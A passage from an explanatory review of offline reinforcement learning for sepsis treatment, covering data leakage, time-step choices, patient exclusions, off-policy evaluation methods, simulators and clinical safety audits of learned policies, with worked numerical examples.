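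The circulation part of the SOFA score could also leak the treatment. If its 24-hour window includes the current hour, the score rises in the same row where the doctor starts a vasopressor.

This leakage would also make extrapolation worse. If the state always revealed which treatment the patient received, each state would appear in the records with only one treatment, and the network would have to extrapolate the values of the other eight. A leak through the estimated resistance or the SOFA score would be less complete, but it would still leave fewer true comparisons between treatments than one would expect from the number of rows.

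The timing error alone probably does not explain why the program recommends vasopressors so often for dying patients. If the vital signs include the drug's effect, patients with low pressures while on a vasopressor are mostly those who did not respond to it, like Patient H. This would make the drug look worse at low pressures, where the program recommends it most. The effect of leakage through the circulation estimates is harder to predict, because the extrapolated values could be too high or too low.

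Researchers could test whether the ambiguity in the formula matters by shifting the treatments one hour later relative to the states, removing the current treatment from the network's inputs, and retraining. If the recommendations barely changed, the ambiguity would matter little.

### How long should a time step be?

Four-hour steps became standard largely because the AI Clinician used them. Sun and Tang list 13 earlier sepsis studies, of which ten used only four-hour steps. One study that tried both one-hour and four-hour steps found that the change significantly altered the learned policy. With four-hour steps, a patient whose blood pressure collapses just after a decision waits almost four hours for the next one.

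To compare step lengths, Sun and Tang trained policies with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The records ran from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it. They defined the 25 actions as rates, so that a fluid level meant the same amount per hour at every step length. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so the estimated values can be read as survival percentages.

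They also tested each policy on records divided into each of the four step lengths. To test a four-hour policy on hourly rows, they repeated each choice for four rows. To test an hourly policy on four-hour rows, they could use only its first choice, because the rows lacked the readings it needed for the next three.

| Policy's time step | Tested on 1-hour rows | 2-hour rows | 4-hour rows | 8-hour rows |
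|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

*Estimated survival in percent; clinicians' value was 94.1. In brackets, the effective number of test patients behind each estimate. These policies used a fixed nearest-neighbour model of clinicians' choices.*

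Sun and Tang conclude that the one- and two-hour policies had the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence for this is weak. The four-hour policy has the highest value in the first column and the lowest in the second, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. For example, the hourly policy's value of 95.8 has an interval from 93.5 to 97.9, which includes the clinicians' 94.1. The test set contained about 2,750 stays, but the estimates on hourly rows are based on the equivalent of 50 or fewer.

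The pattern also changed when Sun and Tang used a neural network to model clinicians' choices during training. With that model, the eight-hour policy had the highest estimated survival on hourly rows, though the effective sample size was only 16. The experiment therefore gives good reason to try several step lengths and report them all, but only weak support for preferring any particular length.

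### A simulated trial of resampling

Frost and colleagues could test the effect of time steps more directly, because they could try out the finished policies on simulated patients. They also reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 had resampled their data into regular intervals. Of the other seven, only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

The team used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests for insulin algorithms. They changed the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random. A program trained in the simulator stood in for a competent clinician, and the records came from its decisions. The team prepared four versions of these records: one with the original decision times, one with a row every ten minutes, one in two-hour windows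 and one in four-hour windows. They trained three learning methods, including conservative Q-learning, on each version.

The policies trained on the original times did best, and both methods that optimised long-term reward clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Results got steadily worse as the data moved to ten-minute rows, then two-hour windows, then four-hour windows. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and some scored up to 60% lower than policies trained on the original times. The usual checks on past records did not reveal this decline when the researchers ran them on the same two- and four-hour windows.

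Conservative Q-learning penalizes rare treatments, but the penalty did not prevent this error. Binning had changed how common treatments appeared in the data, so a policy that stayed close to the data kept the error.

Ten-minute rows also did harm, which is more surprising because they involve no averaging. Frost and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on them learns doses suited to a new decision every ten minutes. If the next decision comes two hours later, a dose meant to last ten minutes continues for the full two hours. The finer rows also split one two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, each with its own chance of error.

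The Pittsburgh program could have the same problem, because it values each action as if it could correct a mistake an hour later. That is true only if someone consults the program every hour and follows its advice. If a doctor checks it every four hours, withholding a vasopressor may be much worse than the program estimates.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real decision times and using a *semi-Markov* model, which allows the interval between decisions to vary. Its Bellman equation is

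Q∗(s, a) = E[ R + γ^τ · max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here τ is the time until the next decision, and R is the reward collected during that time. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* shows how to apply this change to nearly any offline method that learns action values. With the Pittsburgh discount factor, γ^τ is still 0.996 after four hours, so the altered discount would hardly matter. The main benefit would be keeping each decision next to the readings that prompted it.

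Applying this to sepsis requires knowing when doctors made decisions. A chart shows when a doctor changed an infusion, but often not when the doctor checked the patient and left the dose alone. If researchers counted only the changes, they would miss the decisions to wait.

The size of the effect in sepsis is also unknown. The simulated intervals were random and unrelated to the patient's condition, while real doctors return sooner to patients who are getting worse. Frost and colleagues note that their simulated patients are simpler than real ones, which may make the policies more sensitive to lost information.

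### Patients missing from the data

Four studies that learned from sepsis patients in MIMIC-III ended up with groups whose death rates differ by more than a factor of two:

| Study | Patients or stays | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | 17,898 | 2,315 | 12.9% |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | 18,472 | 1,828 | 9.9% |
| Fatemi and colleagues | 19,611 | 1,881 | 9.6% |
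| Sun and Tang | 18,377 | 1,089 | 5.9% |

All four drew on the same hospital's records, so the differences come from whom the researchers included and which deaths they counted. Sun and Tang, for example, kept only stays with at least eight hours of data, so that every patient could appear at all four step lengths. This excludes anyone who died within a few hours, which they acknowledge may bias the results.

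Excluding patients who left intensive care alive but died later in the hospital, as the Pittsburgh study did, is riskier because it depends on what happened after treatment. Suppose doctors give 100 patients a lot of fluid. Ten die in intensive care, ten die later on a ward and 80 go home. Another 100 similar patients get less fluid, and 15 die in intensive care while 85 go home. The true death rates are 20% and 15%. Excluding the ten ward deaths lowers the first group's rate to 10 out of 90, or 11%, which makes the worse treatment look better.

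No label fits these patients well, because their last intensive-care readings mark neither a death nor a recovery. Excluding them may have helped in one respect, by removing some patients who moved to a ward for comfort care. Training the program once with these patients counted as deaths and once without them would show whether its recommendations for fluids or vasopressors depend on the choice of patients.

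Nanayakkara and colleagues also excluded patients with more than a quarter of their values missing. Staff take fewer measurements from patients who are doing well, and have little time to measure those who die soon after arrival. Both groups may therefore be underrepresented, and the program would have less evidence about them than the size of the database suggests.

### Using a policy in another setting

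Much of this research depends on MIMIC, a database of patient records from one Boston hospital. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes how, even before the first sepsis policies, researchers had used an earlier version of MIMIC to predict how much fluid 3,014 patients on vasopressors would need on their second day. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the AI Clinician learned from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, which covers admissions from 2001 to 2012. The latest of those admissions came 14 years before the current treatment guidelines.

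The age of the data matters especially for the Pittsburgh preference score, because part of the score imitates what clinicians did in the past. At β = 0.2, that part has four times the weight of the learned values. A hospital that chose a low β to be cautious would therefore steer its doctors towards the habits of one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. For a low β to be cautious as intended, the hospital would have to retrain the clinician model on its own recent records.

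Even when the doctors and the year are the same, a policy learned in intensive care may not suit the emergency department. The Pittsburgh records start at admission to intensive care, and the 41 numbers in the state do not include the fluid a patient received before then. A patient who has just arrived with a blood pressure of 58 and one whose blood pressure is still 58 after two litres of fluid can therefore have similar states.

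Suppose 300 patients arrive at an emergency department with low blood pressure and each gets a litre of fluid. It restores the pressure in 200 of them, who go to an ordinary ward. The other 100 go to intensive care, where another litre works for 20. In the intensive-care records, a litre of fluid therefore restores the pressure in 20% of patients, although it does so in 67% of new arrivals. A program trained on those records would recommend vasopressors too early in the emergency department, and adding more intensive-care patients would not correct this. The training data would have to start when patients arrive at the hospital, to include the 200 who never needed intensive care.

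## Can a policy be evaluated without treating patients with it?

Researchers try to detect the errors described so far before a policy reaches patients. They use existing records to estimate how patients would have fared if their doctors had followed the policy, a method called off-policy evaluation. It relies on the same kind of data as the learning, so it can go wrong in many of the same ways. It also becomes less reliable the more a policy differs from ordinary practice.

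### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done, and gives those patients more weight. The weight of a patient with T recorded decisions is a product of T ratios:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy gives treatment a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the probability that a doctor does. The policy's estimated value is the average over all patients of weight times total reward.

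If the policy always picks one treatment in each state, π is either 1 or 0, and a single disagreement gives the patient a weight of zero. Here are four invented patients with three decisions each, counting only the rewards for survival and death:

| Patient | Doctors' probability of each recorded treatment | Does the policy agree? | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | Every time | 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5 | 15 |
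| K | 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 | Every time | 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 | −15 |
| L | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | Not at step 3 | 0 | 15 |
| M | 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 | Not at step 1 | 0 | 15 |

The estimate is (5 × 15 − 20 × 15)/4, or about −56, although no patient can score below −15. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives −225/25 = −9. This is within the possible range, but the method introduces some bias. The estimate also depends almost entirely on Patient K, and would be 15 if K had survived.

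The *effective sample size* measures this dependence. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 25²/(5² + 20²), or about 1.5 patients.

### How many patients count?

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested these methods on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients had stayed for 3.7 four-hour windows on average, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the doctors' treatment to differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

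Hourly decisions make this worse. Suppose the policy and the doctor agree on 80% of decisions, independently each time. Over a two-day stay, they would agree on every decision for 7% of patients if decisions were made every four hours, but for only about one patient in 45,000 if they were made hourly. Real decisions are not independent, since a doctor who starts an infusion usually leaves it running. Still, the effective sample sizes in Sun and Tang's experiment were much smaller with hourly steps than with four-hour ones.

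Researchers often cap the weights. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) uses a cap of 1,000 and also changes the policy slightly, so that it gives its preferred treatment 99% of the time and another one otherwise. Pickard and colleagues use a cap of 10. In the four-patient example, a cap of 10 on each patient's weight would move the weighted estimate from −9 to −5, and there is no way to tell from the data which cap is right. Gottesman and colleagues suggest changing the policy so that it offers the doctor several treatments with a level of confidence in each. More of the recorded patients then count toward the estimate, and the policy being evaluated is the one a hospital would use.

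### Nobody recorded the doctors' probabilities

A chart shows that a doctor gave norepinephrine, but not how likely the doctor was to give something else. Researchers have to estimate these probabilities, μ, which Nanayakkara and colleagues give as one reason to distrust off-policy evaluation in sepsis. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) estimates μ by counting how often doctors gave each treatment in the 100 most similar recorded states. The smallest nonzero estimate is therefore 1%, and if doctors gave the treatment in none of those states, the formula divides by zero.

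Small errors multiply along with the ratios. If the model understates each probability by 5% of its true value, a patient's weight after 48 hourly decisions is nearly 12 times too large. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that the estimates tended to be worst for small probabilities, which produce the largest weights. When they calibrated the model, adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies, the largest weights became even larger.

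A perfect model of the recorded decisions would not solve the problem of missing information either. In World 2, the earlier example in which doctors gave a helpful drug mostly to sicker patients, importance sampling would put mortality without the drug at 20%, when the true figure was 35%.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

The main alternative trains a network to predict the policy's value directly. Fitted Q-evaluation uses the equation

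Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Σ π(a′|s′) · Q^π(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over the treatments a′ available in the next state. This is the Bellman equation from before, except that the treatment the policy would choose next replaces the best one. Averaging the result over patients' first states, with the treatment the policy would choose there, gives the policy's estimated value.

This method uses every recorded hour, so the sample does not shrink to a few dozen patients, but its accuracy depends on the network. Where the policy chooses treatments that doctors rarely gave, the network extrapolates, as it does in learning. A learned policy also favours rare treatments that did well by chance, and an evaluator trained on the same patients will overrate them too. Using separate patients for evaluation corrects this error but does not remove confounding.

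The two methods can disagree widely even about ordinary care. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report these values on held-out patients:

| Method | Clinicians | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 8.60 | 9.18 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 17.76 | 18.42 | 0.66 |
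| Weighted doubly robust | 17.50 | 17.80 | 0.30 |

All three methods give the learned policy a higher value than the clinicians' care, by at most 0.66 points. But their estimates for the clinicians' care differ by about 9 points, even though anyone can calculate that value by averaging the rewards in the records. Unless the methods use different reward scales, at least one estimate is wrong by far more than the learned policy's estimated advantage. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a thesis, also found large variability, with overlapping confidence intervals across the policies it compared.

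The *doubly robust* estimate in the last row combines the two approaches. It starts from the value network's prediction and adds a correction for the prediction's error on recorded patients, weighted by the importance ratios. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either the value network or the model of doctors' choices is right. In sepsis both may be wrong, and Luo and colleagues found the estimate unreliable in practice.

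Researchers sometimes convert such values into mortality rates. Yu and Huang estimate a mortality of 11.3% for their best policy, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. That policy used the best of seven reward designs, which combines two rewards that gave 17.2% and 14.7% when used separately. The stated margin of 0.4 points looks far too narrow to include errors in the models behind the estimate.

A policy can also be designed to be easier to evaluate. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes a few treatments, and a separate value network picks among them. The probability of each final choice can be calculated exactly, and fewer importance ratios need capping than when the value network chooses freely. The doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 higher than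 the clinicians' value (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). This is a sounder way to use the records, but the interval cannot account for anything the doctors knew that was not in the charts.

### The policy that never treats critical patients

Nanayakkara and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if μ were known. If a policy never treats critical patients but doctors nearly always do, the critical patients who died get weights near zero, and most of the bad outcomes disappear from the policy's estimate.

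The argument is easy to test with invented numbers. Suppose the policy copies doctors for stable patients and withholds treatment from critical ones, all of whom the doctors treated:

| | Stable | Critical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Deaths under doctors' care | 40 | 80 | 120 (12%) |
| Deaths if the policy were used | 40 | 180 | 220 (22%) |
| Weight of each patient | 1 | 0 | |
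| Deaths counted by weighted importance sampling | 40 of 800 | none | 5% |

The policy would nearly double mortality, and the estimate is that it would cut mortality by more than half.

Ordinary importance sampling gives odder results, because a patient with a weight of zero still counts in the average as someone with a reward of zero. Whether the policy looks better than the doctors then depends on how outcomes are scored. If death scores −1 and survival 0, the policy looks better (−0.04 against −0.12), but if death scores 0 and survival 1, it looks worse (0.76 against 0.88). With the Pittsburgh rewards of ±15, the policy would score slightly below the doctors, at 10.8 against 11.4, although its true value is 8.4. The objection is therefore strongest against the weighted version, which most sepsis researchers use.

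The result also depends on every critical patient being treated. If doctors left 1% of the 200 critical patients untreated, those two would each have a weight of 100. If both died, the estimate would be 240 deaths in 1,000, or 24%, which is close to the truth. But this works only for a single decision, because a patient who is critical for ten hours would have to go untreated ten times in a row, and the few who did would mostly be patients whose families had chosen comfort care.

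Gottesman and colleagues had already seen this with real patients. In one of their comparisons, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors', because the only patients left in the estimate had never needed either treatment. The high score for no treatment in Drudi and colleagues' study fits the same pattern.

### Do patients do better when doctors agree with the program?

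Raghu and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest when the doctor's dose matched the recommended one, as did the AI Clinician study. The plot of mortality against the difference between the two doses is U-shaped. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that picks treatments at random and for one that never treats, and got similar curves. For vasopressors, they could not distinguish these two policies from the learned one.

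Sicker patients get more of the drug and die more often. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so when researchers divide them into quartiles, the typical doses in the lower three are all close to zero compared with the top one. Unless a program recommends the top quartile's dose, the difference between its dose and the doctor's is roughly the doctor's dose. A plot of mortality against this difference then shows only that patients on large doses die more often, which would be true whatever the program recommended.

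The 2018 paper advises researchers working with records to evaluate only policies close to doctors' practice, to inspect the weights and to have clinicians check each stage of the work.

### Random treatment against doctors

Six years later, Luo and colleagues argued that the field still had no agreed way to compare policies, and that many studies left out the simplest comparisons. They ran 17,550 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis patients, varying the policy, the reward, the patient group and the evaluation method. The policies included naive ones, such as random treatment, no drugs and maximum doses of everything.

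The table shows some results for a reward based on NEWS2, an early-warning score calculated mainly from vital signs. Values closer to zero are better, and the clinicians' recorded average was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitating clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
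| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Random treatment scores higher than the doctors under importance sampling and nearly matches the best reinforcement-learning policy. Under the doubly robust method, every policy in the table scores much higher than the doctors, and giving every patient the maximum dose of both treatments ranks second. These evaluations cannot support a claim that deep Q-learning beats doctors, because they support the same claim for giving every patient maximum doses, which nobody would recommend.

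The results were less absurd with other rewards. When the reward depended only on survival, reinforcement learning generally beat the naive policies. With a SOFA-based reward, it won fewer comparisons than simple imitation.

Luo and colleagues still see promise for certain patients. Among those whose risk fell quickly but unevenly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 by importance sampling, compared with −3.01 for imitation. I would not put much weight on this, because the researchers grouped patients by how their risk changed during the stay, which a doctor cannot know when choosing a treatment.

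### Information the data no longer contain

Better estimators would help only if the data still contained the necessary information. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out when they do for a single decision. Data sets usually give identical records to some patients who differed when treatment was chosen. The policy can still be evaluated if, for each treatment, all patients with identical records would have the same importance ratio. Otherwise, adding more patients cannot settle the answer.

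Suppose a data set records lactate only as "raised", and a policy gives a vasopressor only when lactate is above 4. Doctors treated half of all patients with raised lactate, whatever the exact value. The importance ratio for a treated patient is 1/0.5 = 2 if lactate was above 4, and 0 otherwise. Of 100 treated patients, 50 were above 4, and 30 of the 100 died. Because the data set doesn't show which patients were above 4, mortality among those 50 could be anything from 0% to 60%. Data on a million patients in the same proportions would not narrow that range.

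Sepsis researchers merge patients in this way whenever they sort them into a few hundred states or average their readings over four hours. Lee and colleagues draw their examples from video recommendations and a physical-activity study, and they assume that the full history contains everything that influenced the decision, which is not true of hospital charts. They also show that two policies can sometimes be compared even when neither policy's own value can be determined, because the unknown parts cancel where the policies agree. This result could still be useful in sepsis.

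### What does "superhuman" rest on?

Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, avoided importance sampling and tested their policy in a simulator. They sorted patients' hourly readings into 600 states and counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. They built one simulator from 80% of the data, to train the policy, and another from the remaining 20%, to test it. Then they ran 10,000 simulated patients through each:

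| Share who recovered | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day outcome, training simulator | 88.47% | 99.80% |
| 90-day outcome, test simulator | 85.41% | 88.76% |
| 28-day outcome, training simulator | 89.63% | 99.95% |
| 28-day outcome, test simulator | 89.57% | 87.08% |

The claim of "superhuman" performance is based on the second row, a gain of 3.35 percentage points among simulated patients. The policy does worse than the clinicians in the fourth row. Anyone alive at 90 days was also alive at 28, so the two outcomes must come from separately trained policies or different simulators. When Böck and colleagues repeated the training on ten random splits of the data, recovery in the test simulators fell to about the clinicians' level.

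The near-perfect scores in the training simulator show how fully a policy can exploit chance patterns in its training data. Böck and colleagues report that a treatment that was good in one simulator could be bad in the other. Simulating 10,000 patients makes the percentages precise but adds no information about real patients beyond what was in the test records.

Gottesman and colleagues had found that a model built from records gave similarly optimistic estimates. On their scale, the doctors' care scored about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was 70, which would require no deaths and stays about half as long.

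### Simulated benchmarks

Simulators of this kind are more useful for comparing algorithms. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) provides a standard one, built from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, with 716 states and 25 treatments. In the simulator, random treatment leads to 78% survival and the best possible policy to 88%. Because the simulator's rules are fully known, researchers can check whether an algorithm finds that best policy and how much data it needs. They can also generate artificial records, apply an evaluation method to them and compare its estimate of a policy's value with the true value, which they can't do with real records.

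The simulator cannot show what an unusual treatment does to a patient. If a treatment appears 20 times or fewer in a state, Choudhary and colleagues give it the average effect of the more common treatments there. In a critical state where doctors almost never withheld treatment, withholding it would therefore look about as safe as treating at random, and the never-treat policy would again look harmless, though for a different reason. They say that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

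Other teams replace the table of states with a neural network. *Offline Deep Q∗ Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses nine treatments, like the Pittsburgh study, and tests policies on simulated patients. Random treatment scored −8.27, well below the clinicians and every learned policy, so this evaluation passes the check that several of Luo and colleagues' evaluations failed. However, a simulator that scores random treatment poorly can still be wrong about small differences between sensible policies.

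Researchers can also write a simulator's rules by hand. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) describes a simulator with four vital measurements, three treatments that are either on or off, and a hidden indicator for diabetes. A simulated patient dies when three of the measurements are abnormal. This is much simpler than sepsis, but the hidden diabetes distorts the artificial records in a known way, so researchers can see how badly an evaluation method fails when the records omit a variable.

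### What could physiological simulators add?

A simulator based on physiology can predict the effect of a treatment that doctors never gave to patients in a particular state, because its equations come from laboratory and clinical research as well as hospital records. For example, it could predict that blood pressure will collapse if a patient with very low vascular resistance doesn't get vasopressors. The simulated trials that Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested would need a simulator that is more detailed than their own circulation model and separate from it, or the simulator would share the policy's mistakes.

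Researchers then have to check the simulator. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) presents a method for doing this that allows for unrecorded differences between patients. It tests the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source model of the human body, against data from MIMIC sepsis patients on 14 measurements, including heart rate and breathing rate.

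As a simplified example, suppose 60% of patients received a certain treatment and their blood pressure afterwards averaged 75. The other 40% weren't treated, so we don't know what their pressure would have been with treatment, but assume it would have been between 50 and 100. If everyone had received the treatment, the average would then lie between 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 50 = 65 and 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 100 = 85. A simulator that predicts an average of 90 is therefore wrong, however the doctors chose whom to treat. A prediction of 80 falls within this range but may still be wrong.

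The test weakens as treatments get longer. If only 1% of patients received a particular sequence of hourly doses, the same calculation gives a range from 50.25 to 99.75, which rules out almost nothing. A physiological simulator could therefore expose a policy that does obvious harm, such as never treating shock. Determining whether a policy would save more patients than their doctors do needs much more precision, and the simulator would have to be accurate for the treatment sequences where hospital records are least able to confirm its predictions.

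## How far can clinicians check the recommendations?

If neither records nor simulators can show that a policy would save more patients, a hospital could ask its doctors to judge the recommendations. But it would have to decide how to treat disagreements. Suppose a program and a doctor disagree about 100 patients, and the program's choice is better for 60 of them and worse for 40. If the hospital treats every disagreement as the program's mistake, 60 patients get the worse treatment, and if it always follows the program, 40 do. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Advice that is better on average can still be wrong for a particular patient, and the doctor may have no explanation to help recognise when it is.

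How useful a check is depends on what the doctors and the program have to agree about:

| Agreement on | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | Both give vasopressors to 20% of patients | They may be different patients |
| Single cases | Both choose the same dose for this patient now | The doctor may be wrong, so a better choice counts as an error |
| Reasons | Both raise the dose when blood pressure falls | The dose may still be far too high or too low |
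| What never to do | Neither gives the maximum vasopressor dose at high blood pressure | Any danger that nobody put on the list |

### Reading one patient's recommendations

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, rebuilt the AI Clinician and examined its hour-by-hour recommendations. They trained their version on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. With rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, their best policy had an estimated value of about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors' treatment.

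The plot for one patient looked much worse. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of the time, and the program recommended no treatment. Jeter and colleagues blame the use of importance sampling to evaluate the policy and a reward that ignores blood pressure. They also criticise the original program's four-hour averages, but these cannot explain the recommendations for this patient, because the rebuilt version used hourly data.

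The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that the recommendations came from a different model trained on a small part of their data, and called the patient's record "cherry-picked". They pointed out that the patient's doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. They argue that something outside the records probably explains this and that perhaps the patient should not have been in the training data. The program's recommendations may therefore have been closer to these doctors' decisions than to the guidelines.

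A single case can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Komorowski and colleagues restricted the original program to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. They reported that in 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of the patients had received the treatment it recommended. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had received it.

### Counting dangerous decisions

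Three years later, some of the same researchers measured how often the AI Clinician made choices that experts consider dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used clinical opinion and the literature to define four hazards, one for too much and one for too little of each drug, roughly speaking. They then searched 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III for situations in which each hazard could arise:

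| Hazard | Situations found | How often doctors did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour, with a MAP below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| The highest vasopressor dose, with a MAP above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with a MAP of 55 or less and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| The highest fluid dose, with a MAP of 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high pressure in the central veins | 9,409 | 37% |

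The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous choices than doctors for three of the hazards, and did not differ significantly from them for the third hazard in the table. In total, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices and the AI Clinician made 20,079. The team then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, which reduced its total to 18,929.

The retrained program did better than the doctors, but it still made nearly 19,000 choices that its designers had defined as dangerous, because a penalty discourages a choice without ruling it out. A fixed rule could block these choices, but some patients need unusual treatment. For example, doctors may keep blood pressure very high after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain. It would be safer for the program to withhold its recommendation and call a doctor.

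The comparison with doctors is also less favourable to the program than it looks. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited their treatment, but acknowledge that some end-of-life patients remained and would have inflated the doctors' count. They also suggest that doctors tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, citing the untreated patients' tendency to have low SOFA scores. But a patient who gets no vasopressor scores fewer SOFA points for that reason alone, which weakens this evidence.

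Checking recommendations against a list of hazards also misses any hazard not on the list. For example, a program that left a MAP of 58 untreated all night would pass the first rule. The team reduced this problem by repeating the comparison at several blood pressure thresholds, and named further hazards to add, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure.

Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. The retrained policy had an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. If these values use the AI Clinician's usual rewards of ±100, a value of 0 means that about half the patients died, whereas Komorowski and colleagues reported a mortality of 22.5% in their data. In that case, the estimate for ordinary care is too inaccurate for the comparison to show how much the penalties reduced performance.

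### Calculating every possible course

Some safety questions concern a patient's whole stay rather than a single decision. One example is how likely a policy is to let a patient's blood pressure become very low at any point. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) answers such questions for the simulated patients of ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark described earlier. COOL-MC is a tool for model checking, which calculates exact probabilities from a complete model instead of estimating them from a sample.

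In one of Gross's small examples, a treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. The treatment given in that state leads to survival with probability 0.8, so the overall chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. COOL-MC does the same calculation for every path through the benchmark under a given policy.

Gross first calculated that survival must be between 63.3% and 87.5% under any possible policy. Under any policy, at least 53% of patients will at some point have a mean pressure in the lowest quarter of values, so a low reading alone is not evidence of a bad policy. Gross then trained a neural network that reached the maximum survival of 87.5%.

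This network had the best possible score on the usual measure. But when Gross tested which inputs affected its choices, the most important one in 93.4% of states was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

Alternatively, because each state in the benchmark always has the same readings, the network could use the fluid volume to identify the state and then recall the best treatment for it. In either case, the network might fail with a real patient, whose readings would not exactly match any of the benchmark's 716 states. A doctor who saw only the survival figure would have no reason to suspect this.

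The guarantees apply to the benchmark, not to patients. If the benchmark understates the risk of withholding treatment from a critical patient, model checking will reproduce that error. The method also requires a complete model of how patients move between a limited number of states. The Pittsburgh program has no such model, so researchers would have to build one and show that it was accurate.

### Changing one measurement at a time

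A more direct test of a program's reasons is to change one reading and see what happens to the recommended dose. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, November 2026) presents such a test, called a Counterfactual Clinical Audit. Ren and Liao tested two programs trained on MIMIC-III by changing patients' readings in ways for which the Surviving Sepsis guidelines imply a response.

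When Ren and Liao raised the lactate value, one program lowered the vasopressor dose. The other program, which combined conservative Q-learning with measures against confounding, responded in ways that made physiological sense. Ren and Liao argue that the usual evaluations would miss the first program's error, because they score a program higher for resembling past treatment.

They call this error "toxic mimicry" and give the example of a program that may copy the withdrawal of treatment in comfort care. If doctors often stop vasopressors in dying patients with high lactate, a program that imitates them can learn to stop these drugs when lactate is high. A program that maximises value can learn the opposite from the same records, as in the earlier comfort-care example.

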